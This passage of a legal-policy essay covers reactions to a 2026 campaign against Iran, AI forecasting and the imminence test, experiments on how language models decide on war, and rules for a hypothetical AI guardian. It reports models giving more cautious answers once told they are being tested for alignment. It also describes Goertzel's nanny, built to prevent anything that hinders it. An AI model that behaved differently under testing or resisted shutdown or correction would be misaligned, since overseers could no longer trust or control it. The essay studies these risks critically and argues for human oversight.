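Most international lawyers who commented thought the 2026 campaign was unlawful. In early April, more than 100 of them signed a letter calling it a clear violation of the UN Charter, as Common Dreams (2026) reported. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also said the strikes violated international law.

Many governments reacted much more mildly. Canada and Australia said within hours that they supported US action to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies".

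Spain opposed the campaign early, and Italy later joined Spain in calling it illegal. France criticised it on legal grounds but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States.

In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), Shany and Cohen attribute the gap partly to friendship with Washington and hostility to Tehran. They also suggest that some governments regarded the campaign as illegal but legitimate, as many had regarded the intervention in Kosovo, and they see signs of the old right of self-preservation, which the Charter was supposed to have replaced. They find both ideas dangerous because governments could easily abuse them, but they blame the Security Council for leaving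 Israel to face a serious threat alone. A reply, *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026), rejects changing the law to accommodate such attacks.

For now, the mild reactions are weak evidence of a change in customary law. A new rule would require states to believe that the law permits such an attack, and few said it does. Belgium's foreign minister said the operation did not comply with the norms but had to be weighed against the "principle of reality". His Dutch counterpart said international law was not "the only framework". Both were explaining why they would tolerate a possible breach. Canada and Australia came closer to approval, but they endorsed the aim of the attack without stating a legal right to carry it out.

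The attackers said that they were defending themselves in an existing conflict and did not claim a new right. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case, a government that appeals to an accepted exception tends to confirm the rule. Terry Gill, writing for the Lieber Institute after the 2025 strikes, thought it very unlikely that states were acquiring a right to destroy dangerous weapons programmes by force, because the ban on force is so basic that nearly all states would have to accept a new exception.

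Repeated tolerance of such attacks could still weaken the rule against them. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981, but in 2026 several Western governments would not say whether a much larger attack was lawful. If that becomes normal, the rule may remain law while governments stop expecting anyone to face consequences for breaking it. Governments could also cite the silence over Iran to justify attacking another country.

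Later government action has not resolved the dispute. Both houses of the US Congress narrowly rejected early attempts to curb the war. The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) reported that China and Russia were warning against renewed military action in November. Israel's military updated its legal explanation in September and still maintained that the campaign had not started a new conflict. American and Iranian forces were exchanging strikes in December, so either side could also claim that its next attack did not start a new conflict.

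## Whether machine forecasts change the imminence test

Much of the legal argument over Iran was about forecasts of how soon Iran could build a bomb, what its leaders would do with one and whether talks would fail. Intelligence agencies and lawyers gave different answers. If an AI system could forecast attacks much better than people can, a government might argue that it no longer has to wait until an attack is imminent.

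### Advice and automated defence

Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) gave an early account of the legal problem in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*. They expected AI to advise the people who decide whether to go to war and, in some settings, to trigger a defence without waiting for their decision.

A system that advises leaders might use troop movements and intercepted messages to estimate the likelihood of an attack, and compare the harm from a needless strike with the harm from wrongly holding back. Health services routinely weigh false alarms against missed cases in this way, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that leaders are this careful before a war. In the case of the fuelled missiles, such a system might detect that the crews were following the routine of a drill.

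Automated defence is most likely in cyber conflict, where an attack can do its damage before anyone reads the alert. A program could identify the attacking computers and disable them. If two states use such programs, they may be in an armed conflict before either government knows it. Programmers could also let an underwater drone fire on a vessel that seems about to attack, which would amount to automated anticipatory self-defence.

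An enemy could trick these systems into hitting back at the wrong state. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker who does this by routing a cyberattack through a third country and adding forged videos and fake radio traffic. If the victim's counter-attack damages the third country's power grid, that country may start fighting too.

People can also come to approve a machine's advice almost automatically. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, cites a report on Lavender, a system that Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to the report, staff often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving the bombing. A government would surely spend longer deciding whether to start a war, but a leader with a few hours before a possible launch cannot redo the machine's analysis and may feel unable to overrule it.

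### Grimal and Pollard's argument for acting earlier

The legal scholars Grimal and Pollard argued in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) that the law should allow a sufficiently capable AI to authorise self-defence against an attack that is not imminent. By "embodied" AI they mean intelligent robots, though their argument does not seem to depend on the AI having a body. They call this early action "pre-emptive", but it is preventive in the usual sense.

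One objection to the imminence test is that lawful self-defence often comes too late. Once nuclear missiles are in the air, firing back may achieve little except punishment. A machine forecast made years earlier might let a state prevent the attack with much less harm. The legal obstacle is the necessity requirement, because in 2021 it is almost impossible for a state to show that force is the last resort against an attack expected in 2029.

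Grimal and Pollard propose to judge necessity by the circumstances of 2029 rather than 2021. The machine would have worked through the moves open to both sides, so it could predict in 2021 that only force would be left by 2029. Their wording of this shift varies, and the 2029 example is the clearest version. In some places they tie necessity to the moment when the defender acts, and in others to a point that may be "three months or three years into the future".

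Their test has three phases:

1. The machine verifies the threat. The other state must have made a threat that breaches the UN Charter, and the machine must predict that it will be able and willing to carry it out, with consequences as grave as those of an armed attack.
2. The machine applies the test of necessity at the future date and finds that action would be a last resort.
3. The machine checks the target. It may aim only at military objectives, and expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. It must also consider the aftermath, such as whether people could rebuild what the action destroys.

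Grimal and Pollard try the test on a fictional island state, Europa. Its enemy, Hegemone, has said the world would "be best rid of" Europa. Hegemone probes Europa's computer networks and masses troops on an island thirty miles away, calling this an exercise. Grimal and Pollard think Europa would probably break existing law if it used force.

The article then describes a case in which Europa has a machine that predicts an attack has become inevitable unless somebody intervenes. The article would allow the machine to secretly spread messages designed to make other people use force against Hegemone, a practice it calls "self-defence by proxy". Most of the article defends such influence campaigns, and it only briefly discusses whether the machine could also order a direct strike.

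The argument depends first on extraordinary foresight. Grimal and Pollard imagine a machine that has calculated every conceivable move, and they compare it to a chess engine. But in chess both players can see the whole board, and each usually has only a few dozen legal moves. Even then, the engine wins by finding moves that work against any reply, without identifying which reply the opponent will choose. A government with that skill could prepare for several possible futures, but it would not know which one would happen.

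Replacing imminence with necessity would not work even with perfect foresight. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that in 2029 Hegemone will be about to launch and Europa will have no alternative to force. Force will then be necessary in 2029, but in 2021 Europa still has eight years to negotiate, impose sanctions, find allies and improve its air defences. Justifying force in 2021 would also require showing that all of these would fail. In this scenario they might not. If a campaign of messages can avert the attack, a milder measure might avert it too.

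The claim that early action does less harm is often true, since a half-built weapons plant is safer to bomb than a working one. But supporters of the expected-harm argument make the same claim, and it depends on the same uncertain estimates. The checks on targets are worth having, but most of them concern how the defender uses force, not whether it was entitled to use it.

Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that machines have failed badly. They cite a Soviet warning system that reported five American missiles in the 1980s when there were none, and the officer who rightly distrusted it. They argue that lawyers should not judge future machines by old ones. That is reasonable, but it only justifies revisiting the imminence standard once a machine has proved itself. They also concede that two such machines might try to bluff each other, which would make both harder to predict.

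### Whether a machine can judge necessity

Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, accepts that AI could help a government judge whether measures short of force would work. He adds that it might raise the standard of care. A state must judge necessity on the information reasonably available to it, and a good forecasting system would make more information available. If the system indicated that an alarm was false and the government struck anyway, the government would have little excuse for its mistake.

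Roscini doubts, however, that anyone can turn necessity and proportionality into computer code. Necessity depends on whether an alternative was "reasonably" available, which can't be reduced to a number like a speed limit. Deeks and colleagues had raised the same problem for programmers trying to reduce contested legal ideas to a series of yes-or-no choices.

This objection has lost some of its force, because people can use a modern language model to discuss what is reasonable without first writing a rule for every case. The harder problem is that there is no agreed set of right answers for training or testing the model. Lawyers who studied the same facts about Israel's attack of June 2025 disagreed about whether Israel had alternatives. Deeks and colleagues expect a state that reads the right of self-defence broadly to train its system on examples that suit that reading. The system's output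 would then match the government's legal opinion but look like an independent finding.

Other governments would also need to know how the machine had reached its conclusion. The International Court of Justice treats necessity as a strict and objective requirement, and Roscini argues that a bare report of a 90 per cent chance of attack would not satisfy it. The system would at least have to give its grounds. Deeks and colleagues suggest that a system designed to explain its recommendations might let a state explain its reasons more fully than governments usually do. The state would still have to be willing to publish that explanation.

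Katie Johnston, writing in the same volume as Roscini, International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), thinks that even fully autonomous AI has no significant consequences for the legal framework. AI is a way of deciding to use force, or of supplying reasons for the decision, and the law on resort to force does not generally depend on how or why a state decided. A grave attack that a machine launches by mistake is still an armed attack, as it would be if a general had made the mistake. Johnston accepts that lawyers must consider what imminence means when AI is involved, as they must with any new weapons technology.

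This is a good answer to Grimal and Pollard. If it makes no legal difference whether a person or a machine makes the decision, a state does not gain a wider right to strike by giving the decision to a more capable machine. The state may gain better evidence, but it still has to satisfy the same rule.

Renic considers the question from the just-war tradition, which asks when war is morally justified. One of its principles forbids a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and a newer one discourages limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Applying either principle requires estimating probabilities, so both seem well suited to a machine. They also correspond to the estimates a defender needs before any preventive strike of how much the strike would reduce the danger and how much harm the retaliation would do.

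Renic doubts that a machine can supply these figures, partly because "success" has no fixed meaning. In 2011 a forecasting system would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO would quickly defeat Libya's government, but the prediction would not have covered the country's later collapse. He adds that chance and the will to fight are hard to measure, and that planners in the Vietnam War relied on statistics that left out what mattered.

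Some of Renic's criticism applies equally to people. He notes that Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine in 2022. If human forecasts are that poor, an imperfect machine could still be useful. His warning about "success" is more persuasive, because a precise answer to a badly chosen question can make a government overconfident. In the case of the closing site, a system might correctly report a 95 per cent chance of destroying the plant when nobody had asked whether the hostile state would build another.

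### How language models decide on war

Experiments show what influences current language models when researchers ask them to decide whether to go to war. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini five scenarios and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how willing it was to order an invasion. He varied seven features of each scenario, such as the chance of victory and the number of civilian deaths, and ran each of the 128 combinations a hundred times.

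He labelled one scenario "preemptive war", but it describes a preventive one. A country has been under sanctions since a war twelve years earlier, and intelligence services warn that it may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction. The plan is to seize its capital and replace its government. The average score was 33. Each feature changed it as follows:

| Feature of the "preemptive war" scenario | Change in score |
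|---|---|
| High domestic support | +24 |
| High chance of victory | +24 |
| Universal international condemnation | −10 |
| High military casualties | −6 |
| High civilian casualties | −6 |
| Severe economic shock | −6 |
| Window of opportunity closing soon | +3 |

The closing window, which is central to the last-chance test, made little difference here, and the evidence for even that small effect was weak. It had a much larger effect on Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of five models that Chupilkin gave a scenario about a war over spheres of influence. A closing window raised that model's score by 19 points, more than any other feature did. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 played patiently when a crisis had no time limit but tended to take nuclear gambles when it faced a deadline. A government that consults such a model about a closing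 opportunity may get more aggressive advice just because it mentioned the deadline.

The seven features did not include the likelihood that the other country would attack or whether peaceful means remained, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would apply an imminence test if asked. It does show that a model may give a lot of weight to public support, which has no bearing on whether a strike is lawful.

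The models in that study are now old, but Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, put a simpler question to twenty newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The war was meant to force another government to change its policy, which is aggression under the UN Charter, so a lawyer would answer zero in all 32 versions. The models averaged 21 out of 100, and the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of seventeen of them.

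Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell to 7, and every model became less willing to fight. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 27 to almost zero. Civilian deaths became the most important feature for twelve models, mainly because they gave less weight to success and public support. This is a serious problem for certifying a model as a military adviser, because a model that recognises a safety test may give more cautious advice there than in a crisis.

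Models can also give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios. They varied the country the model advised and asked each question five times. In crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions.

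Some of that variation may be harmless, since two reasonable advisers can choose different options in a hard case. The models also differed less on questions closer to the five-year bomb case, about how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme. Only 5 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different answers to those questions, compared with 27 in the crisis scenarios. But a government could hardly tell a court that a strike was objectively necessary if the model advising it might have given a different answer when asked again.

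### Ordinary forecasts and rare attacks

AI systems have become good at forecasting events, which is a different task from recommending a policy. They can also detect some signs of war. Deeks and colleagues mention political scientists who used machine learning to find changes in the news coverage of authoritarian states before armed conflicts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several models whether an American military build-up would lead to strikes while negotiations were still going on. Most of the models' answers described a situation moving towards open conflict, but some interpreted the build-up mainly as a way to gain leverage. All the answers took the troops into account but differed over how much the talks still mattered, which is also where human analysts tend to disagree.

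A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a system can predict rare attacks. Suppose a system monitors 10,000 tense situations, ten of which lead to an attack. It raises the alarm in nine of those ten, and in 1 per cent of the others. That makes about a hundred false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are correct. A forecaster who always predicted peace would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every attack.

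Small probabilities are also very hard to check. In the earlier example, the defender at the closing site needed to know whether the risk of a nuclear attack was 2 per cent or 0.5 per cent. Suppose a system had put the risk at 2 per cent for each of a hundred separate weapons programmes, and none had led to an attack. The chance of that result would be 13 per cent if the system was right and 61 per cent if the true risk was 0.5 per cent. The result would count against the system, but not decisively, and no government has a hundred comparable programmes to test it on. Roscini, and Deeks and colleagues, both point out that armed attacks since 1945 have been relatively few and have occurred in very different circumstances.

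Another difficulty is that a machine's success on questions settled within months does not show how accurately it forecasts five years ahead. The hostile state may also be trying to mislead the system. Deeks and colleagues cite Iraq, which moved troops towards Kuwait in the 1990s without attacking again. A state may threaten war to win a concession, or hide real preparations inside an exercise, and if it knows which signs the system tracks, it can stage them.

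### What early warning does to necessity

If all these difficulties were solved and a machine had a long record of accurate warnings, its forecasts could serve one purpose of the imminence test, which is to ensure that the prediction of an attack is reliable. A forecast of an attack in three years might deserve as much trust as a satellite photograph of fuelled missiles does today.

But imminence also helps show that the defender has run out of alternatives, so an early warning weakens the case for force. Roscini, quoting O'Meara, argues against Grimal and Pollard that the longer the time before an expected attack, the more pressure there is to settle the matter peacefully. If a machine warned of an attack five years ahead, the defender would have that time to try to prevent it without force.

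The same forecast supports force less when it comes early, because the defender has more time to try peaceful measures. Suppose the chance of attack is 80 per cent if nobody does anything, and the defender can try one serious peaceful measure each year, such as sanctions, inspections or a security guarantee to the hostile state. If each measure has a 30 per cent chance of averting the attack, whatever happened to the others, the risk falls to 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7) with time for one measure and to about 13 per cent (0.8 × 0.7⁵) with time for five. These figures are invented, and real measures are not independent, since a ruler who ignores sanctions may ignore inspectors too.

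The warning could also change what the hostile state does. The defender could publish it, show the hostile state that surprise is no longer possible, and ask the Security Council to act. If the forecast led the hostile state to give up its plan, it would be scored as wrong even though it had helped prevent an attack.

A supporter of early action can reply that the chance to use force may disappear while the defender tries everything else. This is a real problem at the closing site, but a machine that can predict an attack years ahead should also be able to predict when the tunnel will be finished. The defender could seek inspections when the digging starts, or work on defences against whatever the plant might produce. It would face a last-minute choice only if the warning came late or it wasted the time it had.

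The reply is stronger if the enemy will attack whatever anyone does, as may be true of the bomb-maker in the farmhouse. If his group will not negotiate, ten months of warning are of little use, and an accurate forecast would strengthen the evidence for a strike that the last-chance test might already allow.

A claim that nothing peaceful would work needs far more proof when the threat comes from a state. The machine would have to predict how the hostile leaders would respond to sanctions, a better offer, a stronger defence and a change in the defender's government. A government can usually try only a few of these, so people could rarely check the machine's predictions about the others. The machine would therefore have a much weaker record of predicting that peaceful measures would fail than of predicting attacks.

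The existing rule can accommodate better forecasts. A forecasting system with a good record could strengthen the evidence that an attack is hours away, or show that it is not. If satellite images showed fuelled missiles and the system identified the activity as an ordinary drill, the defender would have a new reason to wait. But an enemy that knew about the system could disguise a real launch as a drill, so the defender could not safely rely on the system alone.

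## Which standard could bind an AI guardian

An AI guardian would have some authority of its own to prevent catastrophes and would decide when a forecast was alarming enough to act on, whereas machines that advise governments leave the decision to strike to people. No such guardian exists, and no treaty or statute governs when one could use force. Existing law would still apply to whoever ran it. A government whose guardian raided a laboratory in another country would itself have used force there, and a company whose guardian did the same would probably have committed several crimes.

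### Sysops, nannies and preventive policing

Around 2001 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a friendly superintelligence that would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer. It would let people do anything except harm others against their will. It would hardly need an imminence test, because it could stop an assault as it happened, without having to guess years ahead who might commit one. The drawback is that it would control nearly everything.

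The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more modest proposal in a 2011 essay. He suggested building a "powerful yet limited" AI, which he called an AI Nanny, to keep the planet under control while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and change becomes too fast for them to follow, and the prospect worried him. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he described the Nanny as having mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and considered using it to delay the Singularity or prevent it forever.

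According to an Alignment Forum entry on the proposal, the nanny would also be connected to a global surveillance network and control humanity's robots. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* lists some of its built-in goals, including reinterpreting its aims when people prompt it to and handing control to another AI at a set time. Goertzel admits that building it would be risky but thinks it may be a necessary evil. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two other writers on AI risk, objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. If so, the nanny wouldn't give people much extra time, because they would have to do most of the hard work before switching it on.

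Another of the listed goals is to prevent any technology that would hinder the nanny. Taken literally, this requires the nanny to stop the development of a better off switch or a second AI built to keep it in check, however far off either is. Even the Bush Doctrine required a danger to people, but under this goal a danger to the nanny's own position is enough.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument for the kind of power a guardian would have. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. The economist Robin Hanson's reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), quotes Bostrom's example of a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Catching bombers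 after the explosion would be useless there. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide how to respond.

Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their rarity lowers the risk, though it takes only one of them if the bomb is easy enough to make. Their rarity also means that nearly everyone the system watched would be harmless.

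None of these proposals sets a test for how early a guardian may act against a particular suspect. The standards for states apply to a guardian only by analogy, and the analogy has some large gaps.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

A state's best argument for striking early in self-defence is that it might not survive waiting too long. An AI guardian can't make that argument because it would be defending other people. Its position would be like that of an ally in collective self-defence, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that an ally may act only if the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for help. A pandemic threatens everyone, so the guardian would have no particular victim to ask for consent. If it inferred consent from its own forecast, it would be acting without a check that binds allies.

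The police are a closer comparison in this respect. They protect others and sometimes step in before a crime, but they do so under warrants, and courts can free the suspect and award damages. A guardian working across borders would have no such warrants or courts unless somebody created a system to provide them.

A guardian may also have milder means than bombing. It might spot an order for dangerous DNA and ask the supplier to hold it, or warn the right official. Each milder option makes force harder to justify as necessary. But mild measures take little effort, so a guardian would use them far more often than a state uses bombers. If ten thousand orders were blocked every day, people would be closely supervised even if there were no bombing raids.

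States rarely decide whether to start a war, but an AI guardian might assess thousands of cases a year, so even a small error rate would produce many victims. If it examines 10,000 harmless cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of them, it will intervene wrongly 100 times. That may be tolerable if the guardian only sends letters, but not if it seizes buildings. Reducing the 100 errors to one would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent.

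Its errors would also be linked. If each case carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake, the number of wrongful interventions will stay fairly close to 100 a year. Suppose instead that the guardian is usually perfect, but that one year in a hundred a faulty update makes it misread every case. The average is still 100 a year, but people would see decades without a mistake, learn to trust the guardian completely, and then face 10,000 wrongful interventions in one year. Running fifty copies and checking whether they agree would not help, because all fifty would have the same fault.

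Finally, a guardian may have no equal. The rules on force between states are poorly enforced, but a state that breaks them risks retaliation, sanctions and the loss of allies. A single guardian that nobody could resist would face no retaliation, and there would be no exchange of claims and replies from which customary law could develop. The guardian's limits would have to come from its design and from the people who control its tools.

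### A laboratory that may release a pathogen

Suppose a guardian forecasts a 3 per cent chance that a covert laboratory will release an engineered pathogen within a year. It doesn't know whether the host government is aware of the laboratory. It can warn that government, arrange an inspection, cut off the laboratory's supplies or seize the site with robots or hired guards.

Under the strict reading of the UN Charter, the guardian may use force only after an actual attack, so it cannot seize the site until the pathogen is out, when seizing it would achieve very little. The strict reading is at its least attractive in this case. The guardian could still issue a warning or inspect the site with the host government's consent, since neither is a use of force, and suppliers are generally free to refuse an order.

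The Caroline test also forbids the seizure. A 3 per cent chance spread over a year is not an "instant" need, and a guardian that could still inspect has a choice of means. Webster's questions to Britain about warning, waiting and milder steps apply well to the laboratory. The test would no longer forbid the seizure if the guardian saw someone loading sealed vials into a van and the police were two hours away.

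Now suppose the staff will move on Friday to a place the guardian can't find. The guardian will soon lose its chance to seize the site, which meets one of Schmitt's conditions for the last-chance test. Read strictly, the test still forbids the seizure, because a 3 per cent forecast is not evidence that anyone has decided to attack. A looser reading might let the guardian infer that decision from the secrecy, but people also hide laboratories to evade taxes, protect trade secrets or make illegal drugs. Even after Friday, there may be other chances to prevent a catastrophe, for instance by watching for the pathogen and preparing a vaccine.

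The expected-harm standard needs more figures. Suppose a release would kill a million people. A raid would have a 0.5 per cent chance of spreading whatever is inside, and a 1 per cent chance of starting a clash with the host country that kills 300,000. Those two risks add 8,000 expected deaths. The other figures are just as invented:

| Measure | Chance that the laboratory releases the pathogen | Expected deaths from a release | Expected deaths from the measure itself | Total |
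|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3% | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Warn the host government | 2.5% | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Cut off supplies | 1.5% | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Inspect | 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Seize the site | 0.3% | 3,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |

Seizing the site looks much better than doing nothing but slightly worse than inspection. Inspection is the relevant comparison because the formula for preventive war measures the danger that remains after the best peaceful means. But if a release would kill two million people, the expected deaths become 20,000 with inspection and 19,000 with seizure, and under this standard the guardian should seize the site. Nobody can estimate the death toll of an unknown pathogen to within a factor of two, so the guardian would in effect be deciding by its own guess about the worst case.

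A standard of human authorisation specifies who decides but not how much evidence is enough, so people could approve any of the four measures, including seizure on a 3 per cent forecast. It works best if the host government did not know about the laboratory, because its police can then get a warrant and search it that afternoon. If the host government is running the laboratory, permission has to come from outside, perhaps from the Security Council, with the usual problems of vetoes and delay. Buchanan and Keohane's penalties for mistaken force would also need to change so that they fall on whoever operated the machine, because a fine would not deter the machine itself.

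### A graduated rule

The table treats each measure as a final choice, but a guardian that inspects first can still ask to seize the site later. This suggests a rule under which harsher and less reversible measures require a closer threat and more permission from outside. No law or published guardian proposal contains this rule. It combines Webster's questions about milder means, the demand for an identified attack and the case for letting others judge the evidence. It might look like this:

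| Measure | Threat required | Who may order it | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | A credible forecast | The guardian alone | It sends a correction |
| Inspect | Specific signs at this site | A court in the host country, or inspectors under a treaty | The laboratory loses a day |
| Cut off supplies | A refused inspection, or findings that suggest weapons work | Human officials, for two weeks at a time | The operator pays compensation |
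| Seize | Evidence of a planned release that nothing milder can still prevent | A body independent of the guardian and its operator | People may be dead |

The rule lets the guardian act early when a mistake would do little harm. The guardian can send a warning on the basis of the 3 per cent forecast, because 100 mistaken warnings a year would be a tolerable nuisance. It also uses each step to improve the evidence for the next. Suppose a laboratory that is preparing a release would refuse an inspection 90 per cent of the time, and a harmless one 20 per cent of the time. If the laboratory lets the inspectors in, the risk drops from 3 per cent to about 0.4 per cent before they look at anything. If it refuses, the risk rises to about 12 per cent.

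A 12 per cent risk of mass death is alarming enough that a reasonable official might well cut off the laboratory's supplies. But the laboratory is harmless in 88 cases out of 100, which is a good reason not to let refusal alone justify seizing it, unless its country had accepted that consequence by treaty.

The emergency clause is the hardest part of the rule to draft. If the vials are already in the van, the guardian may not have time to assemble a committee. A general exception for emergencies would be dangerous, because the guardian would decide what counted as one, and governments have shown how broadly "imminent" can be interpreted. A narrower exception could let the guardian freeze the situation for a few hours. It might close a road barrier in front of the van while it wakes the officials, and the barrier would lift automatically if they did not extend the order.

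Human permission can also become a formality. Officials who receive a hundred requests a day from a machine that is nearly always right will soon approve them without reading them. The graduated rule reduces this problem by sending officials only the harsher cases, but the officials would still depend on the guardian's account of the facts. The outside body would need its own investigators, and it would be sensible to insert occasional false cases to see whether anyone notices.

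A guardian could also move up the steps by provoking the behaviour it then cites. For example, it might cut off a laboratory's supplies, and the frightened owner might start buying through a front company, which could then look like proof of guilt. Under a sensible rule, a reaction to the guardian's own pressure would not count as evidence unless something independent supported it.

### Catastrophes with no imminent stage

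The strongest objection to any rule of this kind is that some catastrophes give no warning when they are close. A person could carry a finished pathogen out of a building in a coat pocket. In Bostrom's example, someone who decided to build a nuclear bomb might have one within an afternoon. David Abecassis has a similar worry about fully automated AI research. In such cases the threat looks distant until it is too late, so a rule that reserves the harshest measures for close threats will never allow those measures in time.

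One reply is to move the trigger to an earlier, visible act. The draft treaty on superintelligence does this by restricting large training runs, whatever their purpose. A treaty on pathogens could require a licence to make certain DNA sequences, and inspectors could then act against an unlicensed laboratory without predicting a massacre. The trigger must be something that dangerous projects need and harmless people can easily do without. DNA synthesis might meet that condition, but the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's example do not, so there the reply fails and the choice would be between total surveillance and disaster.

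Another reply is that prevention does not have to target or accuse anyone. Suppliers can screen every order, cities can monitor sewage for new diseases, and governments can stockpile masks and vaccines. These measures reduce the harm from an outbreak whether or not anyone forecast which laboratory would cause it. However, they cost money every year, and most governments would rather spend it on something else.

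These replies don't cover some cases. A laboratory could break no licensing rule, show no further warning sign and release something that no preparation can contain. The graduated rule would let that happen. A supporter of early force can fairly say that a million deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of procedure.

Waiving the rule also carries risks. Suppose the guardian accurately forecasts a 3 per cent chance of a release at each of a thousand sites. If it seizes them all, about 970 will be sites that would have released nothing, and a 1 per cent chance of a clash at each seizure would lead to about ten clashes with host countries. Claims that a danger has no imminent stage are also the hardest to check, because the absence of signs is part of the claim, so a guardian with a faulty model of biology could report invisible threats indefinitely.

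The better answer is that the graduated rule limits what the guardian may do, while people can keep a power to go further, like the one the Security Council already has. If a danger has no late stage, the guardian can say so early, publish its reasons and ask for exceptional permission. The objection shows that somebody must be able to act on a distant danger, but not that the machine should do so alone.

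### The fear a guardian may provoke

A guardian can increase the danger it was built to reduce. If laboratories learn that it seizes sites, anyone planning a release has a reason to hurry, and even harmless laboratories have a reason to hide. Suppose fear of the guardian raises the share of harmless laboratories that refuse inspections from 20 per cent to 60. A refusal would then raise the risk from 3 per cent to only about 4, so the guardian would learn almost nothing from what had been one of its best sources of evidence.

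States would also fear the guardian, because a system that can find and seize a hidden laboratory can probably find a hidden missile base, and other governments would have only its operator's word that it would never try. This is the commitment problem, with the operator as the rising state. A rival might bomb the guardian's data centres before it was finished, for much the same reason that the defender wants to bomb the closing site, and that attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

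Physical limits on what the guardian can do would reassure rivals more than promises of restraint. A guardian that can only send warnings can't threaten anyone's missiles. If it also needs the power to seize sites, several governments could share control of the robots so that none could use them alone. In principle, an AI could make more credible commitments than a government, because outsiders could examine its code and test copies of it, which they can't do with a president. But nobody can yet reliably read a large model's intentions from its internal workings, and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

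A guardian should also have no right to defend itself against the people responsible for it. States have a right of self-defense because their people's lives depend on them. A guardian should let officials shut it down even if it predicts, perhaps correctly, that catastrophes will become more likely without it. If it treated its own shutdown as a threat to humanity, it would have a case for resisting every attempt to correct it. Goertzel's nanny has this design flaw because it is instructed to prevent whatever hinders it.

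### What AI developers tell their models

AI companies have not written rules for a guardian, but several publish rules for models that someone might use to build one. These rules all discourage models from taking on that role themselves.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 for its model Claude, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents an article in which the law professor also describes it as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. The constitution is firmer about drastic action. Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, and if it disagrees with an instruction, it may object or decline, which it should prefer to drastic steps of its own. Some of the reasons apply equally to a guardian. Claude often sees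 only part of a situation, people may be deceiving it, and every copy of a model has the same weights, so its mistakes repeat.

Anthropic also sets a few absolute prohibitions, including one against helping to "kill or disempower" humanity, which Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) singled out as crucial. These prohibitions restrict only Claude's own actions. Claude must never help anyone make a biological weapon, but it has no duty to do whatever it takes to prevent one from being made. A guardian would have that duty by definition.

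OpenAI is more explicit that its models should not appoint themselves guardians. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook for its GPT models, already told them not to act as enforcers of law or morality on their own initiative. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

In October 2026 OpenAI added a principle on oversight to its Model Spec that no user or developer can override. The fullest account is a Japanese newspaper article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and it must not hide relevant information from them. The principle also covers human control over future models. It states that GPT's judgment can be wrong even when GPT is confident, and that this judgment does not outrank the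 legitimate decisions of the people responsible. If GPT disagrees or notices signs of dangerous behaviour, it should raise the matter through proper channels where they exist.

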